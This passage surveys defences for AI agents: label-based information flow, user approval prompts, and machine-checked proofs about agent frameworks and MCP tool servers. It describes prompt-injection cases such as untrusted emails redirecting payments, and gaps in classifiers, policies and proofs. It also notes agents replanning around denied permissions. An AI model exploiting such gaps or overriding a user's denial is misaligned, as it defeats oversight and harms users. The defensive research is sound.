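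Errors that survive checking are often subtle. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the remaining errors came from misreading the requirements, not from bad formatting. Those that the automatic check missed had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording, so a human reviewer could easily miss them too. Under default denial, staff will probably notice a rule that is too strict because it stops their work, but they may not notice one that is too permissive until somebody exploits it.

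### Blocking, asking and replanning

When a call breaks a rule, the framework can stop. Costa and colleagues' basic loop does this, which is safe but leaves the user's task unfinished. Microsoft's module can instead ask the user for approval, with a prompt that names the tool and the label that caused the block.

Approval is harder for shell commands, the text instructions that coding agents use to run programs, because a short command can start a long script. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) runs the command first and holds back its effects. It records which files and servers the command reads, and keeps any file changes in a separate layer. If the labels permit the changes, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise, it shows the user which protected files would change, and the user accepts or rejects all the changes together. A network request can't be undone, so Flowsh checks each one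 before sending it. If it blocks a request, the agent can ask the user for permission to retry.

An agent can also take the policies into account when it plans. Prudentia, a system by Kolluri and colleagues, extends FIDES by telling the planning model each tool's policy and the current label of the model's context. The model can then avoid bringing untrusted text into its context when it will later need a restricted tool.

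If Prudentia has to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse that text. For an email that lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the user has to judge the whole email, and any injection they miss becomes trusted text. Prudentia has no similar shortcut for declassification, because whether releasing private data is appropriate depends too much on the particular call.

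Replanning can go against the user's wishes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a user denies permission. This is useful if the agent can finish without sensitive data, but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action itself. A yes-or-no prompt doesn't let the user say whether they object to the action or only to the use of sensitive data. AgentCore's history rules are a blunt remedy that can forbid a sensitive call for a few minutes after a denial.

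### Approval fatigue

Asking the user to approve a tool call only helps if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's tests with dangerous commands are better evidence. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), according to the developer site Hyrax. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and Anthropic used these results to justify letting it replace most prompts by default. The classifier still missed 116 commands, and it would probably miss more if an attacker studied it, given how other classifiers performed against adaptive attacks.

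Smaller studies suggest similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handle files, and user review contributed to 105. In 80, actions had been approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

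Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising by stepping in when needed rather than approving each action. This can work for a long coding task, but it won't stop a single email that leaks a password within seconds.

Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Reducing the number of prompts will not be enough unless the remaining ones also explain the danger. Labels can help because they let the framework show the user that a stranger's email influenced a payment, or list who would gain access to a document.

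### How far labels reduce the number of prompts

Kolluri and colleagues counted how often agents would need approval on AgentDojo without any attacks. Their basic agent asks before every consequential call, and the others ask only when a call breaks a label rule. The counts cover the tasks that each agent completed, and they assume that the user approves every request. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

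| Agent | Approval requests | Tasks completed without any request |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, without labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone removed a third of the requests without lowering task completion, and hiding untrusted text removed many more. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini. It needed 19.2 requests compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

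Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. But its users only asked the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

For shell commands, Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox, which confines commands to a fixed set of files and websites. Both asked for approval whenever they could not guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on 17 office-style tasks, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Its completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on the office-style tasks and 9.7 on Terminal-Bench.

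A sandbox can remove many approval prompts without the need to label data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But a fixed list of permitted websites can't distinguish an ordinary web request from one with a secret in its address. Labels can make that distinction, so their main advantage may be that users get prompts about the right actions.

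*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the framework asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that never triggered a prompt. In a separate scenario, an attacker who split one payment into small pieces always succeeded until the policy also limited the total.

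## Machine-checked proofs about agent frameworks

The code that checks labels and policies can have bugs too, and an attacker may need only one. Tests can't rule bugs out, because they cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step, which removes most of the risk that the proof itself is wrong. Researchers have proved four different things about the software around an agent:

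- The policy engine is correct, meaning that its decisions always match the definition of the policy language.
- A policy has the effect its author intended, such as never allowing a network request after the agent has read a password file.
- The framework enforces the policy whatever the model outputs.
- Information can't flow where its labels forbid it to go.

Proving one of these does not establish the others. For example, a correct engine will enforce a badly written policy. None of the proofs covers the model's behaviour, so an agent in a fully verified framework can still misread a request, choose the worst permitted action or write a false summary.

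### Correct policy engines

Cedar, the permission language behind Amazon's AgentCore Policy, has two implementations. Its developers wrote one in Lean and proved that it denies any request that no rule permits, that a matching "forbid" rule always wins, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. These proofs don't cover the faster version, written in Rust, that production systems run. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cedar relies on differential testing to connect the two, which means running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

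Tether, a Google DeepMind system that checks the shell commands of coding agents, avoids this gap by running the Lean definitions directly. This is slower, so Sistla and colleagues suggest Cedar's arrangement for systems that have to handle more calls. They proved that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial, that nothing can override a policy marked as required, and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

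Rules about earlier events are easier to get wrong, as the simultaneous $2,000 transfers showed. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built an engine for such rules in *LEANGUARD*. A policy can require, for example, that a customer has already confirmed the exact exchange of goods. They defined the meaning of the rules separately from the engine, in temporal logic (a logic for statements about the order of events), and proved that the engine allows a call only if the recorded history satisfies that definition. If evidence is missing or malformed, the engine denies the call.

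On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. But a language-model judge found violations of the benchmark's written policy in about 6% of guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of unguarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, but some violations were to be expected because Sankar and colleagues formalised only the rules that a check on tool calls can enforce.

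A correct engine may also be of little use. For example, an engine that denied every call would be even easier to prove correct. On DTap, a benchmark of injection attacks, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 22.3% to 3.8%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agent could read the customer's records and public data but could not change anything.

When a policy denies a call, Lean can sometimes find a similar call and prove that the policy allows it. If an agent has 40 units left in its budget and tries to spend 70, it could spend 40 instead, provided that the task allows a smaller amount. In a replay of 252 denials caused by argument values, the search found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in two milliseconds. The live system doesn't use this search yet.

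### Policies that mean what their authors intended

Cedar has no loops and its policies can't change stored data, so software can translate a whole policy into a logical formula. A solver then looks for a request that satisfies the formula. In an example from AWS, one rule lets Gold customers process refunds below $100, and another forbids Gold and Platinum customers from processing refunds below $500. To find out whether the "permit" rule ever has any effect, the solver looks for a request that meets this condition:

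```
tier = Gold and amount < 100
and not (tier is Gold or Platinum, and amount < 500)
```

No request does, because every amount below 100 is also below 500. AgentCore rejects such a set of policies and describes the conflict. The same method detects a rule that permits everything, such as one that permits orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. The result covers all possible requests, including those nobody thought to test. But the solver can compare a policy only with another precise statement, so it could not have detected that the musician in the earlier example meant her own band.

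Sistla and colleagues' tool lets users specify a state that must never occur, such as secret data in the agent's context. It then checks that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can produce that state. A proof like this can cover every sequence by showing that no single permitted action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one.

Loosening a policy can break work that the old version allowed. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes two permissions that an engine tries in order. The first allows one deletion of object B, and the second allows one deletion of object A, so an agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves none for B. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old policy forbade.

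Agenra checks such revisions before they take effect. In a test with 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A revision that preserves existing workflows can still be unsafe. For example, if a revision lets an agent email a report twice instead of once, every old workflow still works, but the second email may be what the policy was meant to prevent.

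A proof cannot supply a requirement that the policy's author left out. One Agenra policy allowed an email only if its text came from a tool that removes private fields. The policy did not specify which document the tool had to start from, so the engine also accepted an attacker's document that had gone through the same tool. Shivakumar and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule.

VeriGuard uses a language model to write the policy code and then verifies the code. According to *NOMOS* (2026), it specifies what each policy function must do with Hoare triples. A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before code C runs, Q is true afterwards. A refund limit might look like this:

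```
{amount > 500}  decision = check(amount)  {decision = deny}
```

Nagini, a program that analyses Python code without running it, tries to prove the triple for every amount. If it finds a counterexample, VeriGuard revises the code and runs Nagini again. But when the agent is working, a language model decides which of the agent's data to pass to the verified function. If the model passes an invoice's tax instead of its total, the function will still work as proved, but it will check the wrong number.

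### A framework verified for every model output

Nobody can predict everything a language model might output, so a proof about a whole framework can't depend on predicting it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a proof that assumes nothing about the model. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their code declares the language model as a function with no body and states only that it returns an action, so the proof has to cover every possible action. The result therefore holds even if the model is hijacked or replaced by a far more capable one.

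The PocketFlow interface they verified has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof works like this:

1. An abstract specification describes a simple machine that obeys the policy at every step.
2. A more detailed description covers PocketFlow's main loop.
3. Dafny checks that the two start in matching states. It also checks that, for any action, each step of the detailed loop matches a step of the specification. A rejected action counts as a step with no outside effect.
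4. By induction, every run of the loop matches a run of the specification, so it obeys the policy too.
5. Dafny compiles the verified loop into Python, which is the code that runs.

This proof doesn't involve labels, so it would not stop the attack in the first email example. If the approved list includes the email-sending tool, the verified framework would send the user's mail to a stranger, because the policy checks the tool's name but not the recipient. The method can also handle rules about a tool's arguments, but checking that a recipient is trusted would require labels.

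The guarantee also requires that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. This makes the design of the interface very important. If one of the actions is "run any shell command", the proof establishes only that the framework permitted the use of the shell, and the command can then do almost anything.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that reads the code could write a specification that merely describes it, which the code would satisfy trivially. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They also required Dafny to reject a proof with its key assumptions removed and another with a deliberate error.

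These precautions did not catch everything. In a comparison run, the model had access to the code of a document-search agent. The template for the safety property had no field for this agent's sensitive operation, so the model left the nearest equivalent empty. The property then held because there was nothing to check, and the specification passed every test. A company that relied on this proof would have a verified framework that did not monitor the sensitive operation.

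### Workflows that assume a reliable model

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about the model. The system checks a workflow, which is a written plan that divides an agent's task into steps. Each step has preconditions that must hold before it starts and postconditions that should hold when it ends. Lean checks that earlier steps establish the preconditions of later ones. For example, it can detect a step that reads a field no earlier step creates.

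Lean4Agent's proof assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the model will carry out the step correctly. A language model derives the conditions from the written instructions. After a run, Lean4Agent uses Lean, ordinary programs and a language-model judge to find the step where the assumption failed.

Verifying workflows can help make agents more reliable. Wang and colleagues tested five models on 50 difficult programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by an average of 11.94%. But verification offers little protection against prompt injection, because an injected instruction makes a model do something other than its assigned step.

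### LLMbda: a language with labels on every value

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) introduces LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents, and proves in Lean that information in any LLMbda program follows its labels, including in programs that a model writes during a run. This is stronger than the explicit secrecy result of Costa and colleagues, which covers one fixed agent loop and ignores what the choice of tool can reveal. The LLMbda theorem takes those choices into account.

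LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs define functions and apply them to values. Every value has a label, and every operation passes the labels on its inputs to its result. The current conversation with the model also has a label, the join of the labels on everything sent to the model in that conversation. If the model replies with code, that code runs under the conversation's label, so its results can't be more trusted or more public than the text that led the model to write it.

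Two commands keep conversations apart. `fork` runs part of a program in a copy of the conversation and then restores the original. `clear` empties the conversation. Together they can create a quarantined model in one line:

```
quarantine(prompt) = fork (clear; ask prompt)
```

The quarantined model receives only the new prompt, and the main conversation never contains the prompt or the reply. The program gets the reply as a value, which is still labelled untrusted if the prompt contained untrusted text. The separation between planning and quarantined models is built into CaMeL and FIDES, but in LLMbda a developer can choose where to put it.

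The interpreter also tracks a program-counter label, which records which data determined the current branch. Suppose a program sends the model a message stating that x is false, then, only if a secret is true, sends a second message stating that x is true, and finally requests the value of x. The interpreter blocks the second message because it would add a statement that depends on the secret to a public conversation.

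### Noninterference when the model is random

A program has noninterference if its secrets don't affect what outsiders can see. Language models choose words at random, so two runs can look different even if the secrets are the same. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the visible results. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and the interpreter blocks others.

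Take two starting points that differ only in their secrets, and suppose the program shows an outsider "yes" or "no":

| | "Yes" | "No" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Secret B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The theorem requires the two rows to be compatible, meaning that a single set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as both rows for every visible result. Here 0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" works. If secret A always gave "yes" and secret B always gave "no", each result would need a probability of 1. The total would be 2, so the program would fail this requirement.

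If every run produces a result, compatible rows must be identical, so the outsider learns nothing. If some runs produce no result, the difference between the visible probabilities is at most the average chance of getting no result. This difference is half the sum of the differences for each result. In the table, the difference and the average chance are both 0.15. This property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference because it allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes.

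To prove it, Garby and colleagues construct a second way of running each program. As soon as a computation's label goes beyond what the outsider may see, this version skips the computation and returns an empty value. They prove three facts about it:

- It gives each visible result at least as high a probability as the real program does, because skipping a computation can't make a run hang or fail.
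- It gives the same probabilities for any two starting points that differ only in hidden data, because it never uses that data.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The skipping version therefore provides the single set of probabilities that the definition requires. The argument works for untrusted data as well as for secrets. For untrusted data, the "outsider" is someone who sees only trusted results, and the theorem means that an attacker's text can't change those results.

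### Endorsement that can't leak secrets

A useful agent sometimes has to treat untrusted data as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts a stranger's email into a category, and the agent uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subject lines, so the program first has to endorse the category, marking it as trusted.

LLMbda's `endorse` command changes only the integrity part of a label. It can turn (untrusted, secret) into (trusted, secret), but not into (trusted, public). It also can't make a value more trusted than the branch of the program that runs the command. Code that a model writes after reading an attacker's email is itself untrusted, so it can't endorse anything.

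A second theorem guarantees noninterference for secrets in programs that use `endorse`, no matter what the attacker writes in the untrusted data or how often the program endorses it. Garby and colleagues call this insulated noninterference, because weakening integrity protection doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

The theorem does not protect integrity in this way. If a plan endorses an account number from an attacker's invoice, the payment tool will accept that number. Garby and colleagues suggest two restrictions that developers can add without changing the language. One lets a plan endorse only values from a short fixed list, and the other forbids endorsing anything that depends on an earlier endorsement. They have not yet proved exactly what either restriction guarantees, and the fixed list doesn't work for account numbers.

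### An interpreter that calls the model

The LLMbda interpreter is a Lean function and also the program that calls the language model. In the proofs, the model is an oracle, which works like a table with an answer for each request and conversation, and the theorems hold for every possible table. In a live run, each lookup sends the conversation to the model over the internet and returns its reply.

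Garby and colleagues also proved that if the oracle's answers are random, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that their mathematical definition predicts. The proof assumes that each answer is drawn independently from a distribution that depends only on the conversation. The proofs describe the code that runs, whereas Cedar has a separate production version. The network code and Lean's compiler still have to work correctly.

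### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL also tracks labels through model-written code, but nobody has proved a comparable theorem about it. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak, both at the limits of what CaMeL tracks.

One leak involves a branch that the program skips. CaMeL makes a variable secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable stays public, but its unchanged value reveals that the program skipped the branch, as in Denning's example with *a* and *b*. LLMbda avoids this leak because its programs can't reassign variables. They can change only the conversation, and the interpreter blocks any message that would reveal a secret branch.

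The other leak occurs outside CaMeL's interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that asks for a new plan when one fails and starts again with no labels. Whether the policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. LLMbda's own theorem allows a run to leak one bit by failing, which may be acceptable, but CaMeL's loop can repeat until the whole secret has leaked. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this danger, but without a formal guarantee.

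Label tracking therefore has to include the code that restarts a failed run. This also applies to LLMbda, because a company could reintroduce the leak by running the verified interpreter inside an automatic restart script. Garby and colleagues also found an ordinary bug in CaMeL, which treated untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into a fixed string.

The paper's own agent, Randori, avoids retries on real data by first testing its plan in a simulated bank, where tools return harmless data and payments have no effect. When the plan works there, the model writes a final version, and only that version runs on the real account.

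### Results on the AgentDojo banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 16 user tasks, nine attacks, three models and three repetitions. They also reran CaMeL with two of the models. These are the numbers of runs completed without an attack, out of 48, with 95% confidence intervals for the rate:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
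| Randori | 36 (75% ± 18.9) | 36 (75% ± 20.0) | 31 (64.6% ± 22.0) |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 30 (62.5% ± 24.2) | 26 (54.2% ± 23.3) |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 (66.7% ± 23.4) | Not reported | 34 (70.8% ± 21.4) |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 (37.5% ± 26.6) | Not reported | 18 (37.5% ± 26.6) |

Randori always enforces its labels, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. The intervals are wide because there are only 16 different tasks. Even the intervals for the agents that completed 36 and 18 runs overlap slightly. Because those two agents attempted the same tasks, a paired comparison might show a clearer difference.

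The agents also enforced different policies. Garby and colleagues simplified the rules for Randori, and some of its tools are less strict than CaMeL's. For example, its payment-scheduling tool requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient. Randori can also endorse untrusted data, which accounts for five or six of its completed runs with the two models tested with and without endorsement. So not all of Randori's higher utility can be credited to the language or its proofs.

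Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both runs used GPT-5.2 and paired the same task with the same attack, a replaced payment file. That pairing also succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation. Randori blocks this attack if endorsement is switched off, but then it can't pay a genuine bill from a file either.

That result is less impressive than it looks because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never involve, so fixing the plan in advance was enough to stop the attack. The other 47 combinations are a better test of the labels. Randori resisted all 47, but with so few cases the 95% interval for the true rate of resistance has a lower bound of 92.4%. CaMeL with GPT-5.2 also resisted all 47 with its policy checks off, so they were not a hard test. The attack text was fixed, and nobody has tested Randori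 on AgentDojo's other three environments or against an adaptive attacker.

### What the proofs take for granted

Each proof depends on something that the proof checker did not check:

| System | What the proof establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The engine follows the definition of the language | The Rust version behaves like the Lean version |
| Tether | The engine is correct, and permitted actions never lead to a state the user has ruled out | The system notices every file and network operation |
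| LeanGuard | Only calls that satisfy the policy run | The recorded facts are true, and no call bypasses the check |
| VeriGuard | The policy code meets its stated conditions | A language model passes it the right data |
| PocketFlow | The main loop obeys its policy for any model output | All outside effects go through the loop |
| LLMbda | Information follows its labels | The first labels are correct, and tools check them |
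| Lean4Agent | Earlier steps provide what later steps need | The model carries out each step correctly |

The initial labels must be correct, as in every framework that uses labels. LLMbda's theorem would still hold for the mislabelled bug report in the GitHub example, but it would not prevent an injection.

Tools must also work as described. Shivakumar and colleagues use a tool that removes private fields from a report, and the engine labels the tool's output public. If a bug leaves a salary in the report, the engine will let the agent send it. Similarly, a hacked company directory could supply an attacker's address, which the engine would accept as authoritative.

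Side effects are hard to describe completely. A program can copy a file through dozens of operating-system mechanisms, and Tether has to recognise each one from the program's requests to the system. If it misses one, a copy of a secret file may keep a public label. Sistla and colleagues look for such gaps by generating random sequences of file operations, running them through randomly chosen mechanisms, and comparing Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. This is a sensible check, but it can't prove that there are no gaps. LLMbda's evaluation avoided the problem because its tools were LLMbda functions acting on a simulated bank. Garby and colleagues list the lack of a general way to describe outside tools and data as a limitation.

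Most of the proofs also leave out time. The PocketFlow proof does not cover timing or simultaneous operations, and Agenra assumes the framework handles one call at a time. LLMbda has no clock, so an agent that takes longer when a salary is high could reveal the salary without violating the theorem. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) raises two more difficulties for runtime checks on agents: some effects can't be undone, and some rules depend on a fallible judgement. A rule against sending offensive emails has both problems.

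*PerMIT* (2026), which proves integrity theorems about an agent's stored memory, has the same limit. Lean certifies that the theorems hold for a formal description of the memory, but not that the description matches the software in use.

### The falling cost of proofs

Few software projects have used formal verification, largely because experts had to write the proofs by hand. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, since the proof checker rejects any false step a model invents, and the model tries again.

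Evidence from 2026 supports that prediction. For PocketFlow, each run of the process that generated specifications and proofs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny then checked each path through the agent in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. These figures come from only four runs on two small agents. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which concerns a method for learning simple automata, reports that the first models the team tried invented lemmas and left gaps in proofs. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 later added the main theorems about the finished program's correctness, but the team had written the core of the proof by hand and reviewed all of the model's changes.

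Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a similar experience. Verifying VEIL, the subject of one of the company's papers, took one to two times as long as writing the paper and uncovered a real bug. But the team also found that a mistake in the definitions the proofs relied on had made one theorem weaker than intended. The proof checker could not detect this mistake, and the team found most such problems only after building a tool to help people review the theorems.

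A verified production framework is more realistic now that proofs are easier to produce, but existing proofs are still far from covering one. Moon and Varshney name LangChain, a widely used framework, as a natural next target. They expect frameworks of that size to need dozens of kinds of action, compared with PocketFlow's four, and more complicated control flow. Production frameworks also run several tools at once, restart failed calls, load third-party plug-ins and let agents use a shell. Each of these features conflicts with an assumption behind at least one of the proofs above.

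A more practical goal is a small verified core that approves or denies every tool call, surrounded by ordinary code. Agenra already works this way in the laboratory and uses labels, while Cedar is in commercial use without labels. Models have improved quickly at writing proofs, so a framework maker could plausibly build a verified core with labels within a year or so. Extending the proof to parallel calls, plug-ins and shell commands would probably take several more years, much of it spent describing how the tools behave rather than proving theorems about them.

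## Passing labels between tool servers and agents

Even a fully verified framework needs a source for its first labels. An agent that uses GitHub, a mailbox and a web search often reaches all three through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that other organisations run. The framework receives the text, but often only the server has a record of whether a file came from a private repository or who else received an email. The server therefore has to send the label with the data, and every program in between has to pass it on.

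### How a label gets lost

MCP doesn't require any program to pass labels. According to *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), the specification defines no isolation between servers, and the model's context mixes their outputs with no record of where each came from. An attacker who controls one server can therefore influence calls to another. Banning data transfers between servers is a poor substitute for tracking the data. In the paper's test, a strict ban reduced attack success to 8.7%, compared with 31.7% when users had to authorise transfers, but utility fell from 87.4% to 61.8%.

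A label can also disappear within one system. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a runtime that checks labels when data moves between tools through a special channel. If the agent reads the data in full and then copies it into an ordinary argument, the next tool gets a string without a label. The runtime can prevent this by giving the agent a reference to the data instead of the text, as long as the agent can't get the text some other way.

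Files cause the same problem when one session saves a secret and another reads it later. Flowsh, the shell described earlier, stores the label in the file system's record of the file, so a later command picks up the label even if it opens the file under a different name. Programs outside the sandbox can still change the label, because Kim and colleagues trust the rest of the user's computer.

### Four hints about what a tool does

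Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to describe each tool with four optional hints:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

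The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume the worst about a tool with no hints. It should also distrust any hint from an untrusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during the original review how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers left each client to decide, based on what it knows about the server. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients trust a server simply because it has been installed.

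Many servers provide no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers from the official registry, all of a type that runs on the user's machine. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of these had no hints. Each server with tools had hints on either all of them or none.

Hints seem more common on remote servers, but one publisher inflates the figure. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found at least one hint on 74.0% of 98,291 tools. That publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on all of them, and without it the figure was 52.8%. A filled-in hint may therefore only mean that the publisher used a template. Publishers marked just 3.1% of all the tools as destructive.

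These hints describe a tool before it runs, so even with better coverage they could not serve as labels for its results. GitHub's file-reading tool can return a public file on one call and a private file on the next, and only a label on each result can distinguish them.

### Proposal 1913 and its status

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations were open. The most comprehensive, number 1913, comes from Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. It would let servers attach trust and sensitivity information to individual results, and it includes rules for combining that information, which a draft post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises:

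- A session's sensitivity can rise but never fall.
- A yes-or-no hint stays on once any result has turned it on.
- The list of sources grows as data moves from one context to another.

These rules work like the label joins described earlier, but a sensitivity level can express less than a set of readers. It could mark Priya's sales figures as sensitive but couldn't record that Alex may read them and Marco may not.

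Three of the other proposals would each add one hint, one for unsafe output, one for secrets and one for trust. Proposal 1984 covers governance and user interfaces. A separate proposal, 1862, would let a client check what a tool will do before calling it.

The maintainers suggest asking whether an annotation is a hint, which remains useful if some servers get it wrong, or a contract, which has to be true. They think contracts belong in the runtime or the authorisation system. This is a problem for 1913. A false "trusted" label is worse than no label, so 1913 looks like a contract whenever a client relies on it to allow an action. It could still work well inside a company that runs both the client and the servers.

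By late 2026, proposal 1913 had not entered the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April, lists it as a draft and allows the interest group discussing it to make only recommendations. The list of changes in the July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes no new tool annotations or data labels. The nearest addition marks some responses "public" or "private", but this only tells shared caches whether they may store a copy. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, has five priority areas. One is agent identity and enterprise security, but none is specifically about annotations or labels.

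The procedure is also slow. Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a working group normally has to sponsor a proposal before formal review. An interest group can't sponsor one, but it can start a working group to do so. A proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant after 180 days, and one outside the roadmap's priorities waits longer and must meet a stricter standard. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, announced in November that the specification will have two releases a year, so missing one means waiting about six months. Standard labels therefore seem unlikely in the next release.

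### Microsoft's labelled messages

Developers can try out labels without waiting for the standard, because MCP messages have a metadata field, `_meta`, that accepts custom entries. The maintainers recommend the field for testing ideas, and Microsoft used it for a prototype in 2026. Software that doesn't recognise the entries ignores them, so it can still communicate with systems that use labels, but it doesn't pass the labels on.

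This is a simplified version of Microsoft's example, in which an agent posts to a chat channel:

```
{
  "name": "SendMessageToChannel",
  "arguments": {
    "channelId": "sales",
    "content": "The launch is on Friday"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": {
        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": "public"
      },
      "$.arguments.content": {
        "integrity": "trusted",
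        "confidentiality": ["alex", "priya"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The addresses on the left use JSONPath, a notation for pointing to part of a message. `$` means the whole call, and `$.arguments.content` means only the text of the post. In this example, the agent has read something untrusted, but the text is trusted and only Alex and Priya may read it. This could happen if the agent passed the text in a variable. A part without its own label, such as the channel name, inherits the label of the part that contains it. A container with no label gets one from its contents.

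Tool results carry labels in the same way, so a server that supports labels can combine the labels on a call's arguments with those of any other data it read, and return an accurate label for the result.

A server can also publish a policy with each tool. Microsoft writes these in Rego, an existing policy language, and adds a way for a policy to look up facts by calling the server's read-only tools. The policy for this chat tool works as follows:

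1. If the context is trusted, allow the post.
2. Otherwise, ask the server who belongs to the channel.
3. If every member may read the text, allow the post.
4. If not, ask the user, and name the people who would gain access.

Suppose the channel's members are Alex, Priya and Marco. The context is untrusted and Marco isn't a permitted reader, so the user sees a request that names Marco. This is the "either" policy from earlier, but with an up-to-date list of recipients.

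### The labels on GitHub's server

GitHub's MCP server adds much simpler labels to its results than the format allows. Each label covers a whole result and has two possible values for integrity and two for confidentiality. According to the label package's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the package only defines labels, and a separate service enforces them.

Assigning these labels still requires judgement. The rule described earlier trusts issues from private repositories. But in the code change that added labels to issue searches, gokhanarkan marks every result untrusted because users write issues. Marking everything untrusted is safer but makes the agent ask for approval more often. A search across several repositories gets the join of the repositories' labels.

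When GitHub's server reads a single issue and can't find out whether the repository is private, it sends no label. Omitting the label is reasonable only if the client handles unlabelled data cautiously. Microsoft's agent framework doesn't do so by default, so a failed lookup could leave a private issue unprotected.

### A gateway for servers without labels

Most servers send no labels, so Microsoft has also released a gateway that sits between them and the agent. It adds labels to results and publishes policies on the servers' behalf. Somebody has to supply three things for every tool:

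- An output schema lists the fields in the tool's results, so that labels can refer to them.
- A labelling function, written in Python, works out the result's labels from those on the arguments.
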